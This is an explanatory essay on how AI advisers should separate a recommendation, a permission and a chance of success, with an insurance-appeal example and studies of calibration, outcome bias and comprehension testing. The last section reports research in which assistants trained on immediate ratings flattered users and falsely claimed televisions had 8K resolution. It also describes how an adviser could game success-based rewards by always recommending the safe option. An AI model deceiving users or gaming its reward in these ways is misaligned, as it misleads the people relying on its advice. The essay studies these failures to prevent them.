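In some settings, readers can use both the range of possible outcomes and the forecaster's confidence. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021), participants used charts of possible overnight temperatures to decide how to allocate resources. Some also learned how confident the forecaster was. Participants became more cautious when the chart showed a wider spread of temperatures, and also when the forecaster was less confident. Padilla and colleagues recommend giving both.

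The chart and the confidence rating were separate in that study, so its results are compatible with ICD 203. For AI advice, the simplest solution is to replace the confidence level with a range and a reason. "There's a 30% chance of winning, but it could be anywhere from 20% to 40% because no past appeal matches yours exactly" gives the claimant more information than "moderate confidence" does. Any statement of the adviser's confidence in its recommendation belongs in a separate sentence.

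### Words, numbers or both

People generally prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers. Words are easier to produce and don't suggest more precision than the speaker has. They also protect the speaker, because nobody can prove that "a real chance" was wrong.

For advice about a decision, a forecast given as a number has two large advantages over one given in words. The claimant can compare 30% with the break-even chance, and the adviser can later check how well calibrated its forecasts were. The main advantage of words is that they also convey what to do, but an adviser that states its recommendation in a separate sentence doesn't need the forecast to convey it.

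The best argument against numbers is that they may come from a model's own poorly calibrated estimate of its confidence. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 versions of small and medium-sized language models on multiple-choice questions. The models' stated percentages were the worst calibrated of the measures compared, worse even than their verbal hedges. The models also gave multiples of five disproportionately often. These percentages were about whether an answer was correct, not whether an action would succeed, but the result is still a reason to base a forecast on the outcomes of similar cases instead of asking a model how confident it is. If the adviser has no such basis, it should say that it can't estimate the chance instead of giving an invented "65%" or a vague "good chance".

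Stating a probability in both words and numbers works better than using words alone. David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from climate reports. Readers came closer to the intended meaning of "very likely" when the sentence itself included "90% chance or greater" than when they could look the term up in a table. Samples from 24 countries gave similar results.

However, adding a word to a number may do harm. In a study by Knapp and colleagues (2016), people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment's side effects when the description said "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated them far more when it also used a word such as "common". The number should therefore come first, and any word beside it should be plain and agree with it. "You'll probably lose" is a fair description of a 70% chance of losing. It also counters the tendency to hear the recommendation as a promise of success,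 although nobody seems to have tested it for this purpose.

Rounding also helps because, as Ulmer and colleagues point out, people take round numbers as approximate and others as exact. An estimate of "about 30%" suits rough evidence better than "31.4%". The break-even chance of 22.5% can keep its decimal because it follows by arithmetic from the costs and payouts.

### Whether candor costs an adviser trust

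Advisers often hide their doubts because they expect people to prefer confidence. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested that expectation in 11 studies with 4,806 participants (*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 2018). Participants received advice, forecast uncertain events, and then either rated the advice or chose between two advisers.

People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose, they picked an adviser who gave uncertain advice more often than one who gave certain advice. However, Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

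A later paper, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), reports 12 studies, with 17,615 participants, of whether people use uncertain advice. In one, participants predicted how many points two football teams would score in total. They then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45 points, and some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Finally, they chose whether to submit their own forecast or the model's, with a bonus for accuracy.

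In 11 of the 12 studies, people relied on the advice more when it came with a range, though not every difference was statistically significant. The pattern held for wide and narrow ranges, for good and poor advice, and whether or not people knew the adviser's record. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may distrust anyone who claims to know the future exactly. A range may also show people that their own guess is implausible.

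This is strong evidence that an adviser can admit uncertainty about a quantity without losing influence. It is weaker evidence about the appeal, because giving a range for a football score is different from telling someone that the recommended action will probably fail. A claimant who hears "30%" may well become less willing to appeal, which is the right effect if they can't afford to lose $1,500.

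Some evidence does favor sounding confident. Gaertig and Simmons cite research in which people assumed that confident advisers knew more, and preferred overconfident advisers when they couldn't easily check accuracy. Someone who files one insurance appeal in a lifetime can't easily check it. But when people learn that the advice was wrong, confident speakers lose more credibility than those who hedged. An AI system that answers millions of people will give many of them wrong answers. And even if overstating the odds attracted more users, those same users would give up $3,000 because of a false promise.

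The experiments also suggest attaching the doubt to the outcome rather than to the adviser. Teigen cites a study in which people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain". An adviser can say "the appeal has a 30% chance", whereas "I'm not sure about this" leaves the claimant wondering whether to ignore the whole answer. If the adviser is unsure because it hasn't seen the policy, it can name the missing document.

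### Vague advice and uncertain results

A recommendation can be clear even when the result is uncertain. If an adviser recommends an appeal that has a 30% chance of success, it is a mistake to express that uncertainty by weakening the recommendation to "you might want to consider appealing".

Vague recommendations are easy to ignore. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Woolf, Schünemann and colleagues, 2012) reports that Dutch family doctors followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 35% of the time. The clear recommendations may have been easier to carry out, so clarity might not explain the whole gap. But in an experiment with written cases of back pain, specific guidelines led to more appropriate and fewer inappropriate orders for nerve and muscle tests than vague guidelines did.

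The vague advice in such guidelines leaves out what to do. A doctor who reads that patients should receive a treatment "if clinically appropriate" still has to work out when it is appropriate. By contrast, "Appeal before the 60 days are up, though you'll probably lose" makes both the action and the odds clear.

A forecast can't replace a recommendation. Some guidelines state only that a drug is effective against hay fever, without saying whether doctors should prescribe it instead of the alternatives. A chatbot does the same when it answers "Should I appeal?" with "many appeals succeed".

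Advice should be no more specific than the evidence supports. Cervical smear tests are effective at any interval from one to three years, so a guideline requiring exactly two years would be clear but would rule out reasonable choices. When the evidence supports a range like this, an adviser should name the range and say that any choice within it is fine.

### Writing the answer

An adviser should check permission first, but it should usually open with the recommendation, because that is what the user asked for. If the rules forbid the action, the answer should open with that instead. Each claim then gets its own sentence:

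1. **Recommendation.** Name the action, the alternative it beats and the aim or condition that the ranking depends on.
2. **Chance of success.** Define success by outcome and date, then give a number, a range and the source of the estimate.
3. **Reason.** If the recommended action will probably fail, explain why it is still the best choice.
4. **Permission.** Name the rule that allows the action, with any deadline or condition.
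5. **What would change the advice.** Give the fact or figure that would make another option better.

The last item also appears in ICD 203, under which analysts should, where appropriate, identify signs that would alter their judgments.

Here is an invented but typical chatbot answer to the claimant who asks whether to appeal:

> It's great news that you can appeal! Insurers overturn a lot of denials, and you have a strong case. Appealing is the right move. If you send in your documents promptly, you should be in good shape.

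"Great news" turns permission into encouragement. "A strong case" is a forecast without a number, and a misleading one for an appeal that loses 70% of the time. The answer also never mentions the $3,000 that the claimant would give up. A full rewrite could read:

> I recommend appealing instead of taking the $3,000, if you can afford to lose the $1,500 it costs. I estimate a 30% chance that the insurer pays the full $20,000 within 90 days of receiving the appeal. I base that on similar appeals, and your real chance could be anywhere from 20% to 40%. You'll probably lose, but appealing is worth $4,500 on average after the cost because a win pays $20,000. Your policy lets you appeal within 60 days of the refusal, unless you accept the offer first. I'd recommend the offer instead if the insurer raises it above $4,500, or if someone who knows these cases puts your chance below 22.5%.

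Many users will want something shorter:

> I'd appeal instead of taking the $3,000 if you can afford to lose $1,500 and the refusal was less than 60 days ago. You have about a 30% chance of getting the $20,000 and a 70% chance of losing $1,500, but on average appealing pays more than the offer.

If the claimant replies "just tell me yes or no", the adviser can still include the forecast:

> Yes, if you can spare the $1,500, but you'll probably lose.

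"Yes" alone would be shorter, but it could mean that the appeal is allowed, is the best option or will win. The short reply leaves out the range, the calculation and the deadline. That is acceptable only if the adviser has checked the deadline or mentioned it earlier in the conversation. If the adviser hasn't seen the policy, the honest short answer is "I can't say yet. Send me the policy, and don't accept the offer in the meantime."

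### When a claim can be left out

Most advice doesn't need to state all three claims. An adviser can omit a claim if the user would guess it correctly, or if a wrong guess would do almost no harm. For example, a user doesn't need to hear that the quicker route to the airport is legal, or how likely a recommended soup recipe is to turn out well.

The adviser should say whether an action is permitted whenever that depends on a deadline, a place or a condition. They should give the chance of success whenever the user could lose something and success is far from certain, especially when the best option will probably fail. In an emergency, they should give the instruction first and can give the odds later. They can leave out the odds for a forbidden option, such as the altered invoice.

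The adviser can leave out the recommendation if the user asked only about the rules or the odds, or if the choice depends on values that the user hasn't mentioned. A short sentence such as "I'm not saying you should" keeps the user from reading the rest of the answer as a recommendation.

### Phrases that merge the claims

Some common phrases combine two or three claims. The replacements below use figures from the insurance case where needed. The list omits GRADE's "we recommend" and "we suggest" because each contains only one claim, though readers may miss the difference in strength. Teigen found that people trust a plain statement more than the same statement preceded by "it is certain that", so adding "definitely" to a replacement is unlikely to help.

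| Phrase | What it merges | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "This will work" | A recommendation and a promise of success | "I'd choose this. It has about a 30% chance of working." |
| "You're good to go" | Permission and approval of the plan | "The rules allow this. I haven't assessed whether it's a good idea." |
| "It's the right move" | The best option and a successful one | "It's better than the $3,000 offer if you want the highest average return." |
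| "You have a strong case" | Deserving to win and being likely to win | "Your policy seems to cover this, but similar appeals win only about 30% of the time." |
| "You should be fine" | Permission and a good outcome | "You won't owe a penalty, but you'll probably lose the deduction." |
| "You can get $20,000 back" | What is possible and what is likely | "A win pays $20,000. You have about a 30% chance of winning." |
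| "It's worth a shot" | A recommendation and a hint of poor odds | "I'd try it because it costs little, but it will probably fail." |
| "I'm 95% sure about appealing" | Confidence in the advice and the chance of winning | "I'm almost certain that appealing is the better choice. It has a 30% chance of winning." |
| "I can't recommend that" | Forbidden, worse than another option, or unlikely to work | "That's fraud, so I won't help," or "That's allowed, but the offer is better." |

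## Checking what users understood and how the advice turned out

The claimant may misread even carefully worded advice, and a careful estimate can still be wrong. A developer can check the wording before release by asking readers what they understood. Checking the estimates takes longer because the developer has to wait for results and compare them with the advice.

### Three questions for readers

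A basic comprehension test takes a few minutes. People read the adviser's answer to the claimant and then answer three questions:

1. Do the rules allow the claimant to appeal?
2. Does the claimant have a better option than appealing?
3. Out of 100 people like the claimant who appeal, how many would get the full $20,000 within 90 days?

The first two questions need "the answer doesn't say" as a choice, because that is the correct reply when the adviser has left out a claim. The third question repeats the adviser's definition of success so that nobody counts a partial payment as success.

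The main measure is the success rate readers infer minus the rate the adviser stated. If the adviser said 30% and a reader infers 55%, the gap is 25 points. This separates the reader's misunderstanding from the adviser's error, since a reader can correctly understand an inaccurate forecast.

An average gap can hide large errors in opposite directions. If half of readers say 10 and half say 50, the average is exactly 30. The developer should also report how many readers expect near-certain success, such as 90 or more out of 100.

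The developer can measure how much the recommendation itself affects readers' estimates by showing a random half of them the forecast without it. Suppose these readers put the chance of a successful appeal at 33% on average, and those who also read "I recommend appealing" put it at 45%. Since both groups saw the same forecast, the recommendation raised the average estimate by 12 percentage points.

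Asking for a probability before and after the advice is another way to isolate its effect. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) did this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. In their study, 377 US residents looked at photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI system then gave the recommendation "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved most when they had been nearly sure of the opposite answer, and hardly at all when they had already been nearly sure of the recommended one.

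That experiment concerned a fact about a photograph, not the success of an action, but the same method can be used here. Asking claimants for their estimate before they read the advice would show whether someone who expects a 90% chance of success afterward got that idea from the adviser or already had it. Asking beforehand may make people pay more attention to the odds than they normally would, so the developer should ask only some of them beforehand.

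### How many readers to test

Suppose 40% of readers of the current answer expect near-certain success, and the developer hopes that a new version will cut this to 25%. The number of readers needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.25. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, the risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The result is 7.84 × 0.4275 ÷ 0.0225 = 149, so the test needs about 150 readers per version, or 300 in all.

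| Fall to detect | Readers per version |
|---|---|
| 40% to 20% | About 80 |
| 40% to 25% | About 150 |
| 40% to 30% | About 350 |
| 40% to 35% | About 1,470 |

With 150 readers per version, the test could also detect a difference of about 8 points in the average gap if individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points.

The readers should resemble the people who will use the adviser. Someone paid a small fee to read about a stranger's claim has less reason to hope for a win than a person who needs the $20,000.

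### Lessons from cancer trials

Cancer researchers have long tried to measure what patients understand about their treatment, and the results depend heavily on the question asked. *Assessment Tools to Examine Illness Understanding in Patients with Advanced Cancer* (Tu, de la Rosa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 articles from 16 randomized trials. Researchers had asked about the purpose of treatment in nine ways, five of which appear here.

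| Question | Answer counted as accurate | Share of patients who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a goal of your therapy to get rid of all your cancer? | No | 26–36% |
| Will your current treatment cure your illness? | No | 30–33% |
| How likely is chemotherapy to cure your cancer? | Not at all likely | 49–57% |
| What is the primary goal of your treatment? | Anything but a cure | 67% |
| What are the goals of chemotherapy, according to your doctor? | To control the cancer, ease symptoms or prolong life | 87–88% |

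The trials also differed in their patients, so the wording doesn't explain all of this variation. But the questions about the likelihood of a cure and the doctor's goals came from the same trial. Two weeks after deciding on treatment, about half of its patients said a cure was not at all likely, and nearly nine in ten correctly reported their doctor's goals. So at least a third knew what the doctor was aiming for but didn't rule out a cure.

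A developer should ask readers both "What chance did the adviser give?" and "What do you think the chance is?" If readers get the first question wrong, the wording has failed. If they get it right but give a higher number for the second, they may be hopeful or know something the adviser doesn't. Tu and colleagues similarly suggest asking patients separately what they remember hearing, what they took it to mean and what they hope for.

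Researchers also scored answers differently across the trials. Some accepted "unlikely" as an accurate answer about a cure, while others accepted only "no chance". A developer who compares two versions of an AI's answer has to keep the questions, choices and scoring the same, and should settle the scoring before seeing results.

One trial's test of whether patients had realistic expectations depended partly on luck. The researchers asked patients to estimate their chance of living at least two more years, then compared each estimate with the outcome, which they scored as 1 if the patient lived that long and 0 if not. They called an estimate realistic if it differed from the outcome by less than 0.5, and 38% of patients passed. A patient who correctly estimated a 25% chance would fail this test by surviving, and a patient who estimated 50% would fail whether or not they survived.

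Clearer information doesn't always improve understanding. Of the four trials that mainly aimed to improve it, only one succeeded, using a decision aid about chemotherapy. In another, a video and booklet made no significant difference. In a third, giving patients an incentive to answer accurately also had no significant effect, which is weak evidence against the idea that patients know the odds and merely give hopeful answers.

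### Which changes help

Two recent sets of experiments tested changes that a developer might make to an adviser's display. Both concern whether people follow wrong answers, not whether they expect a recommended action to succeed.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence labels by giving 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right half the time. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched whether the advice was right (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), but by only 2 points when the label was misleading.

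The 20-point gain is more than a real adviser could expect. Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but they were right every time, whereas a calibrated adviser is wrong three times in ten when it gives 70% confidence. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so advice may have helped more on the puzzles with matching labels. The result is better evidence that misleading labels do harm. Over the whole session, the high and low labels matched the advice eight times and misled seven times, yet participants were more willing to accept advice with a high label.

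People are also poor at noticing when an AI is overconfident. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants with an overconfident system recognized the problem. Participants with the overconfident system relied on it wrongly 41% of the time, compared with 28% for those with a well-calibrated one. Showing confidence may not help by itself. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), it reduced over-reliance on the AI but increased under-reliance, and it didn't directly improve performance.

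The other experiments tested warnings. In Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified tissue samples for an imaginary disease by judging whether most of the cells were dark or light. A simulated AI system gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60 samples, always of the same kind.

| Experiment | What participants read about the AI | Errors on samples where the AI was wrong |
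|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% |
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 2 (198 adults) | No warning | 30% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% |
| 3 (243 adults) | No warning | 35% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. The results of the first experiment favored the error rate, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. The general warning worked in the second experiment but made no significant difference to AI-assisted decisions in the third, which used the same wording, so a developer can't assume that a warning that worked once will work again.

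The first experiment also shows that knowing an error rate is different from using it. Of the three groups, the students who read nothing about accuracy followed the AI's wrong advice the most, but they later gave the closest estimate of how often it was wrong (22%, compared with the true figure of 17%). A comprehension test should therefore include a question that requires a decision, such as "The insurer raises its offer to $6,000. Should the claimant still appeal?" Readers who understood that the appeal is worth $4,500 on average will say no.

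The claimant can read a warning about AI error and still not know that the appeal will probably lose even though it is worth making. A developer could test an answer with and without a sentence that gives the odds, such as "About 70 of 100 people in your position would lose the $1,500."

### Judging decisions by their results

After release, reviewers will know which appeals won, so outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) can distort their view of the advice.

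*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated the bias in five experiments. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case described a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

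In another experiment, which resembles the insurance case, a man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They also rated the decision to take the $200 higher if the gamble would have lost (15.1) than if it would have won (9.3).

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. FORRT's replication atlas entry, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists this as a successful replication and the only one so far.

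Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it. In the replication, the 44 people who said outcomes shouldn't count still gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. Most of the others thought outcomes should count, so many users will probably think it right to judge an adviser by its results.

Baron and Hershey point out that results can be fair evidence. If a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect that the decision-maker missed something. A series of results can also correct an estimate of the odds. An adviser can remove the need to guess what it knew from the result by saving the information it had when it gave the advice. Reviewers can then judge the ranking before they learn what happened, and use many results together to check the forecasts.

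### Three records

A developer should keep a separate record for each claim.

| Record | What to save with the advice | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The rule, its date and the conditions checked | Calling a forbidden action allowed, or an allowed one forbidden |
| Rankings | The options, the user's aim, and the costs, payoffs and chances used | Missing a better option that the adviser could have identified at the time |
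| Calibration | The stated chance, the definition of success and the deadline | A success rate further from the stated chance than luck would explain |

Results are a poor guide to permissions, because an insurer may pay an altered invoice without noticing the fraud. Someone who knows the rules has to check a random sample of answers against the rules in force that day. The sample should include answers that called an action forbidden, since a claimant who wrongly hears that the deadline has passed may never find out. Even if the expert finds no errors in 300 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 1%. (The upper end of the 95% range is roughly 3 divided by the number checked.)

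For rankings, the reviewer looks for a missing option, a wrong assumption about the user's aim or an arithmetic mistake. If page 12 of the policy excludes the claim and the adviser never asked to see the policy, the adviser made an error. If the adviser asked and the claimant sent only the first ten pages, the adviser might still be at fault for not noticing that pages were missing, but not for not knowing what they contained.

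The same advice can pass one check and fail another. An adviser that recommends the altered invoice and gives it an 80% chance of getting paid may be perfectly calibrated while telling people to commit fraud. An adviser that recommends appealing rather than accepting a $6,000 offer is right about the rules and the odds but ranks the two options wrongly. A single score for "advice quality" would not show the developer which fault to fix.

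### Forty appeals

Suppose the adviser tells 40 users in the claimant's position to appeal, and estimates that each has a 30% chance of winning. All of them appeal within the 60-day limit, and 10 win.

The permission record has no errors. For the calibration record, the expected number of wins was 40 × 0.30 = 12, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.30 × 0.70), or about 2.9. Ten wins is 0.7 standard deviations below 12, which is well within the range expected by chance and gives no reason to change the forecast.

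The ranking also held. The 10 winners received $20,000 each, or $200,000 in total, and the 40 appeals cost $1,500 each, or $60,000 in total. The group therefore netted $140,000, compared with the $120,000 it would have received by taking every offer. A reviewer who only counted failures would conclude that the adviser was wrong in 30 of the 40 cases.

| Wins | Net from appealing | Compared with taking every offer |
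|---|---|---|
| 8 | $100,000 | $20,000 less |
| 9 | $120,000 | The same |
| 10 | $140,000 | $20,000 more |
| 12 | $180,000 | $60,000 more |

Just two fewer wins would have left the group worse off than accepting the offers would have. That would not have proved the advice wrong either, because if the true chance is 30%, a group of 40 will win eight or fewer appeals about 11% of the time.

The 10 wins also don't prove the forecast right. The true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 40%, and if it is below 22.5%, the offer would have been the better choice. If the true chance is 30%, the developer needs about 260 appeals for an 80% chance of showing that it is above the 22.5% break-even point. Until then, it makes sense to keep adding cases and not rewrite the advice after one bad batch.

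### Missing and late results

The 40 appeals were easy to score because the rejected option had a fixed value of $3,000. Usually nobody learns how the rejected option would have turned out, so the developer needs a comparison group. It can get one by randomizing the recommendation when the options are close. Where randomizing is impractical or unethical, reviewers can only check the reasoning behind the ranking.

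Users who report back may not be typical. Suppose 80% of the winners reply to a follow-up message but only 40% of the losers do. The developer hears of 8 wins and 12 losses, a success rate of 40% when the true rate is 25%, and may wrongly conclude that the 30% forecast was too low. Because 20 users didn't reply, the developer knows only that the number of wins is between 8 and 28. The developer can narrow this range by choosing a random half of the silent users and trying hard to reach them, or by getting the decisions from insurers with the users' consent.

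Some users will ignore the advice. A forecast of how an appeal will turn out can't be checked for users who don't appeal, so the calibration record should leave them out. The developer should still count them, since users who do appeal may have stronger cases than the rest.

Slow results cause a similar problem. If insurers quickly approve simple appeals and argue over difficult ones, most decisions in the first month will be wins. The developer should wait until 90 days have passed for every appeal in a group, then count any undecided appeal as a failure, because the forecast was for payment within 90 days.

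Checking forecasts of rare successes takes far more cases. If an action has a 1% chance of success, a group of 40 users who try it will have no successes about two-thirds of the time. The developer can combine results from similar actions or check forecasts of an earlier step, such as whether a job applicant gets an interview. But an adviser can be accurate about interviews and still overestimate the chance of a job offer.

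### What ratings teach an adviser

Developers also use feedback to train AI advisers, most commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to give answers that raters prefer. A user who rates an answer immediately doesn't know how the advice will turn out, so a confident promise of success may get a better rating than an honest estimate of a 30% chance.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of this problem in *RLHS* when they trained small language models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the features of three products, while a simulated customer had to rely on the assistant's description. When the training used ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily, but the average benefit to customers fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. In one example, the assistant said that two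 televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Models that gave advice on restaurants and courses also earned higher ratings while helping users less.

Liang and colleagues addressed this by simulating what happened after the purchase and showing it to the rater before asking for a rating. With this training, satisfaction and actual benefit rose together. Most of the ratings came from a language model, but the researchers also report that real people got better results from assistants trained this way.

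Other evidence, from users' ratings, is less direct. Participants in the logic-puzzle study rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the confidence was justified made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). In all three warning experiments, people who followed more of the AI's wrong advice also rated the AI as more helpful, perhaps because people who trust AI do both. By contrast, users in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found a chatbot less useful when it was instructed to make them feel confident in their leanings.

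Waiting for the result before asking for a rating could create the opposite problem. In the shopping experiments, a disappointed customer had usually received bad advice, because the assistant could see most of the products' features. A disappointed claimant, however, may have received good advice and been unlucky. If raters see one result from the appeal and one from the offer, they will prefer the offer 70% of the time, and the adviser will learn to recommend it. Showing raters the results of 100 appeals, with the average payout, would make the comparison fairer.

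No published experiment seems to have tested whether ratings push an AI adviser towards safe options in this way. The closest evidence is Baron and Hershey's last experiment, in which 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them. Drawing a red card would win each of them $20. In one version, the classmate first chose a deck with an unknown mix of colors and then an ordinary deck. After two losses, 12 students became less willing to let the classmate choose again and 3 became more willing. After two wins, 1 became less willing and 13 became more willing. Yet the losing classmate had decided better, because switching away from the unknown deck made more sense after a loss than after a win. Users who abandon an unlucky AI adviser would also push its developer towards safe options.

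Training on raw success rates would favor safe options even more strongly. Accepting the offer succeeds 100% of the time and appealing succeeds 30%, so the adviser would recommend the offer even if it were $10. The adviser could also raise its success rate by choosing an easier goal, such as getting the insurer to accept the appeal for review.

Scoring the forecasts properly doesn't remove this incentive. Even with perfect calibration, the average Brier score is 0.21 for an appeal with a 30% chance of success and a perfect 0 for the certain offer. If the developer scores only the forecasts for whatever the adviser recommends, the adviser can improve its score by always recommending the offer. The developer can avoid this by training the forecasts on past cases, where the adviser can't affect which action people took. The recommendations can then have a separate reward, based on whether reviewers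 who don't know the result agree with the ranking. Users' immediate ratings are still useful for what users can judge right away, such as whether the answer was clear.
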